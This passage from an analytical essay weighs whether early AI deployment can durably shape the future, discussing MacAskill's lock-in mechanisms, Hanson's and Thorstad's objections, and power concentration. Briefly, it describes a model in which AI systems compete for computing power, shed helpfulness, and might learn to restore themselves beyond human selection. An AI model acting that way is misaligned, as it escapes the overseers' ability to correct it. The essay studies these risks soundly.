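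Ord doesn't conclude that progress is bad. He doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely, and he allows that the truth may lie between the two. Even if progress itself causes the danger, bringing it forward could be good if humanity skipped a stretch of development along with its risks. He also points out that the argument applies only to speeding up every kind of progress at once. Speeding up the screening of genetic material without speeding up the design of viruses may make the future longer.

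### MacAskill's case that AI makes lasting effects more likely

MacAskill accepts that the effects of most past choices have not lasted, but he thinks this will change. He compares the situation to a roulette ball, which nobody can predict while the wheel spins but which always settles in one slot. He is looking for effects that could easily have been different, last for a good part of civilisation's future, and make that future predictably better or worse. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future might be, mostly through something other than extinction or AI takeover.

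His argument assumes that people will probably develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially any intellectual work a person can, and that technology will then advance very fast. He gives seven mechanisms, four of which would let people control the future for longer.

A dominant government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, store copies of the AGI in many places, and regularly start up the original to check whether newer versions had drifted from its aims. MacAskill compares consulting the original to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they had meant. In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution run by AGI in this way could last for millions of years, because error correction can preserve digital information almost perfectly.

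The economist Robin Hanson made the best objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his review of an earlier version of MacAskill's argument. He noted that firms, cities and computer programs can already last indefinitely, yet their values change and software degrades. Finnveden and colleagues answer that an institution could consult fresh copies of an AI, let many of them vote, and if necessary ban whatever lines of thought made them drift. They argue only that this is feasible, not that anybody will do it. It also requires people to control advanced AI reliably, which they can't yet do.

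Many regimes have ended when their ruler died, and immortality would prevent this. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind and staffing the army and the Politburo with the copies. However, people change their minds within an ordinary lifetime, and a ruler who lived for a thousand years would have much more time to do so.

*Designed beings* could inherit exactly the values their makers chose. Most new minds will probably be AI systems, and a dictator whose subjects all sincerely approved of him would not need secret police. But the designers' choices have to survive competition. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI systems that compete for computing power, so the kinds that spread fastest become most common. Helping people uses resources that a system could have used to spread. In the model, helpfulness survives only because many copies can fail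 at once and people choose to restore the helpful ones first. If people can't tell which systems were helpful, or the systems learn to restore themselves, that advantage disappears.

*Self-modification* would let people make their own beliefs permanent, as when a zealot makes himself unable to doubt his religion. Finnveden and colleagues suggest expecting less of this because almost nobody may want to pursue a goal they could never change later.

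The other three mechanisms would remove the disruptions that have usually ended attempts at control. At *technological maturity*, when people have invented nearly everything they can, new inventions would no longer threaten those in power. But those in power would first have to keep control through all the remaining inventions. A *global concentration of power* would end competition between countries. Hanson doubts that any one power will get so far ahead, because he doesn't expect AI to improve suddenly enough in one place.

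Finally, *defence* could become much easier than attack, so that whoever holds territory keeps it. MacAskill thinks this could happen once people settle other star systems. The rule for dividing up the stars would then matter a great deal. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage that new weapons eventually removed, and nobody knows whether fighting between stars would be different.

### From ten years to ten thousand

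Control that is temporary at first could become permanent. A government that can keep power for 10 years might use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this reaching *lock-in escape velocity*.

Ten such periods, starting at 10 years and doubling each time, add up to 10,230 years. If the government has a 90% chance of getting through each period, it has a 35% chance of getting through all ten. If the periods were all 10 years long, it would need to get through 1,023 of them, and its chance would be practically zero. The argument therefore depends on whether a government can keep doubling the length of the periods without becoming less likely to get through each one, and there are hardly any historical examples of that.

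MacAskill thinks the framers of the American Constitution may nevertheless have managed something like it. Their liberal values have lasted for over 250 years in recognisable form, and would last far longer if the United States developed superintelligence first and built those values into institutions run by AI. This partly answers Garfinkel. The framers couldn't foresee AI, but they could foresee that a powerful country with a liberal constitution would tend to spread liberal ideas. However, the United States hasn't developed superintelligence or built liberal values into AI-run institutions, and it may never do so.

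MacAskill's mechanisms more strongly support the claim that effects could last than the claim that people can tell which effects will be good. Immortal rulers, for instance, might become wiser or more stubborn. He is most convincing about dictators, because people who seize absolute power are more likely than others to be cruel. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in most important century lock-in*, made a similar argument about the importance of this century and admitted that his treatment of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy".

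### Avoiding a catastrophe

Early users of AI could have a lasting effect by preventing a disaster from which humanity would never recover. In response to Garfinkel's talk, one reader pointed out that an AI accident might kill everyone, whereas the Englishman of 1780 had no chance to prevent anything comparable. This route also does well on Ord's test, because nobody can undo extinction.

The first users of a powerful AI can have a lasting effect by preventing a disaster that would end humanity, but only if somebody is about to cause one, their work prevents it rather than just postponing it, and humanity survives the dangers that follow. Early access to Mythos Preview probably doesn't meet the first condition, since even a very bad year of hacking wouldn't end humanity. A better candidate is getting a screening system for genetic material into use before AI can help novices design viruses.

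The last condition is the weakest. David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that, under a range of assumptions, the higher people think existential risk is, the less they should value reducing it. Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century. It will then survive 4 more centuries on average. If the first users of powerful AI cut this century's risk to 19%, that average rises to 4.05. But if this century is the only dangerous one, and humanity will last another 10,000 centuries if it gets through, the same cut adds 100 centuries on average, which is 2,000 times as large a gain.

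MacAskill gives another reason why preventing extinction may be worth less than it seems. He thinks that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another intelligent species would more likely than not evolve on Earth. He also thinks it about 50% likely that aliens would settle this part of space if nobody on Earth did. If those civilisations would be as good as a human one, preventing extinction might be worth about 75% less. His numbers are guesses, but a 75% reduction matters much less than Thorstad's objection.

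### Shifting power early

First users might also gain power that they never lose. For that to happen, their head start has to make them much stronger than their rivals, they have to use this strength to keep them from catching up, and at least some of MacAskill's mechanisms have to work.

The value of a given lead depends on the speed of progress. If a leading country's capabilities double every year, a rival six months behind has about 70% of what the leader has. If capabilities double every month, the rival has less than 2%. MacAskill therefore expects that even a small lead could become decisive if AI starts to improve itself very quickly.

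The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that the rival stays six months behind. Rivals roughly caught up with Mythos Preview within seven months. A rival can also copy faster when there is more to copy. But a leader that expected to win everything would presumably guard its model much more carefully than Anthropic or OpenAI has so far.

It is also hard to know in advance who should win. Giving a democratic government early access may protect it from a dictatorship abroad, but a later president could misuse the same systems at home. This is another reason to share the best models among several independent groups, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend.

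### Shaping the institutions that handle later AI

The first uses of AI could leave behind laws, habits and tools that people still rely on when more powerful systems arrive. Forethought expects early changes to affect who holds power, how people think about AI and what tools they have at that point. Nuclear inspections show that arrangements from a technology's early years can last for decades. Early arrangements for AI will help later only if they are good, survive, and suit systems far more capable than those they were made for.

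Whether the effects survive is the most doubtful part. In Lo and Zhao's model, regulators can make AI systems helpful by banning unhelpful ones, but the helpfulness gradually disappears after the bans end unless people keep rewarding it. Rewarding helpful systems takes effort and benefits everybody, including those who don't contribute, so people are tempted to leave it to others. The model isn't based on data, but many rules fade in the same way when nobody has a reason to keep enforcing them. An early rule is more likely to last if it gives somebody a reason to enforce it, as when insurers charge less to hospitals that use audited systems.

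Early habits could also last when they shouldn't. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose personal AI assistants learn their values and, by acting on those values, pull people back towards what they used to believe, even as circumstances change. Suppose that in each period an assistant moves its user's values a fraction *a* of the way towards its picture of them, and updates that picture by a fraction *b* of its distance from the user's actual values. If circumstances drift steadily and other influences are ignored, the equations imply that people's values lag behind circumstances by 1 + *a*/*b* times as much as they would without assistants. With *a* at 0.2 and *b* at 0.05, the lag is five times as large, and raising *b* to 0.2 reduces this to twice as large.

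There is a little real-world evidence of something like this. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) found that the range of concepts in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, narrowed around the release of new model versions. That is far from showing that anyone's values are stuck. A developer could also make assistants update faster with a single new release, so the effect would last only while developers didn't notice it or preferred it.

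### Will later AI labour swamp early efforts?

This early work may be tiny compared with what AI can do later. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that AI's total research capability will grow between ten billion-fold and a hundred trillion-fold in the ten years after AI matches human researchers. They think that decade would likely bring a century's worth of technological progress, even though experiments and factories would slow it down.

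Suppose 50 people spend ten years working out how AI systems should negotiate treaties, which is 500 years of work. If AI systems later do the equivalent of a million years of research every day, they could repeat it in 43 seconds. Anyone who could wait for those systems would gain almost nothing from the earlier work.

Forethought replies that people can't always wait. Later researchers, human or AI, can work on later changes, but only people alive now can affect the first ones. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, had reached a similar conclusion about existential risks in general. He recommended giving priority to dangers that might come early, because nobody knows when each danger will come, more people will probably work on later ones, and extra work on a problem achieves less as more people join in.

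But acting early also makes it harder to see what will help. In 2014 Ord wrote for the Global Priorities Project that some work is worth more when done early, such as choosing a direction, improving one's own abilities and helping a field grow. He recommended leaving more of the detailed research on particular risks for later decades, when people would know more about them. If AI progress is as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, the time for that research may be only a few years away.

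The objection is therefore strong against early research that AI could redo before anybody needs the answer. It is much weaker against preventing a catastrophe that would come before all this AI labour exists, and against early choices that determine who directs that labour. Billions of AI researchers could quickly replace a poor safety standard with a better one, but only if the people in charge of them wanted to.
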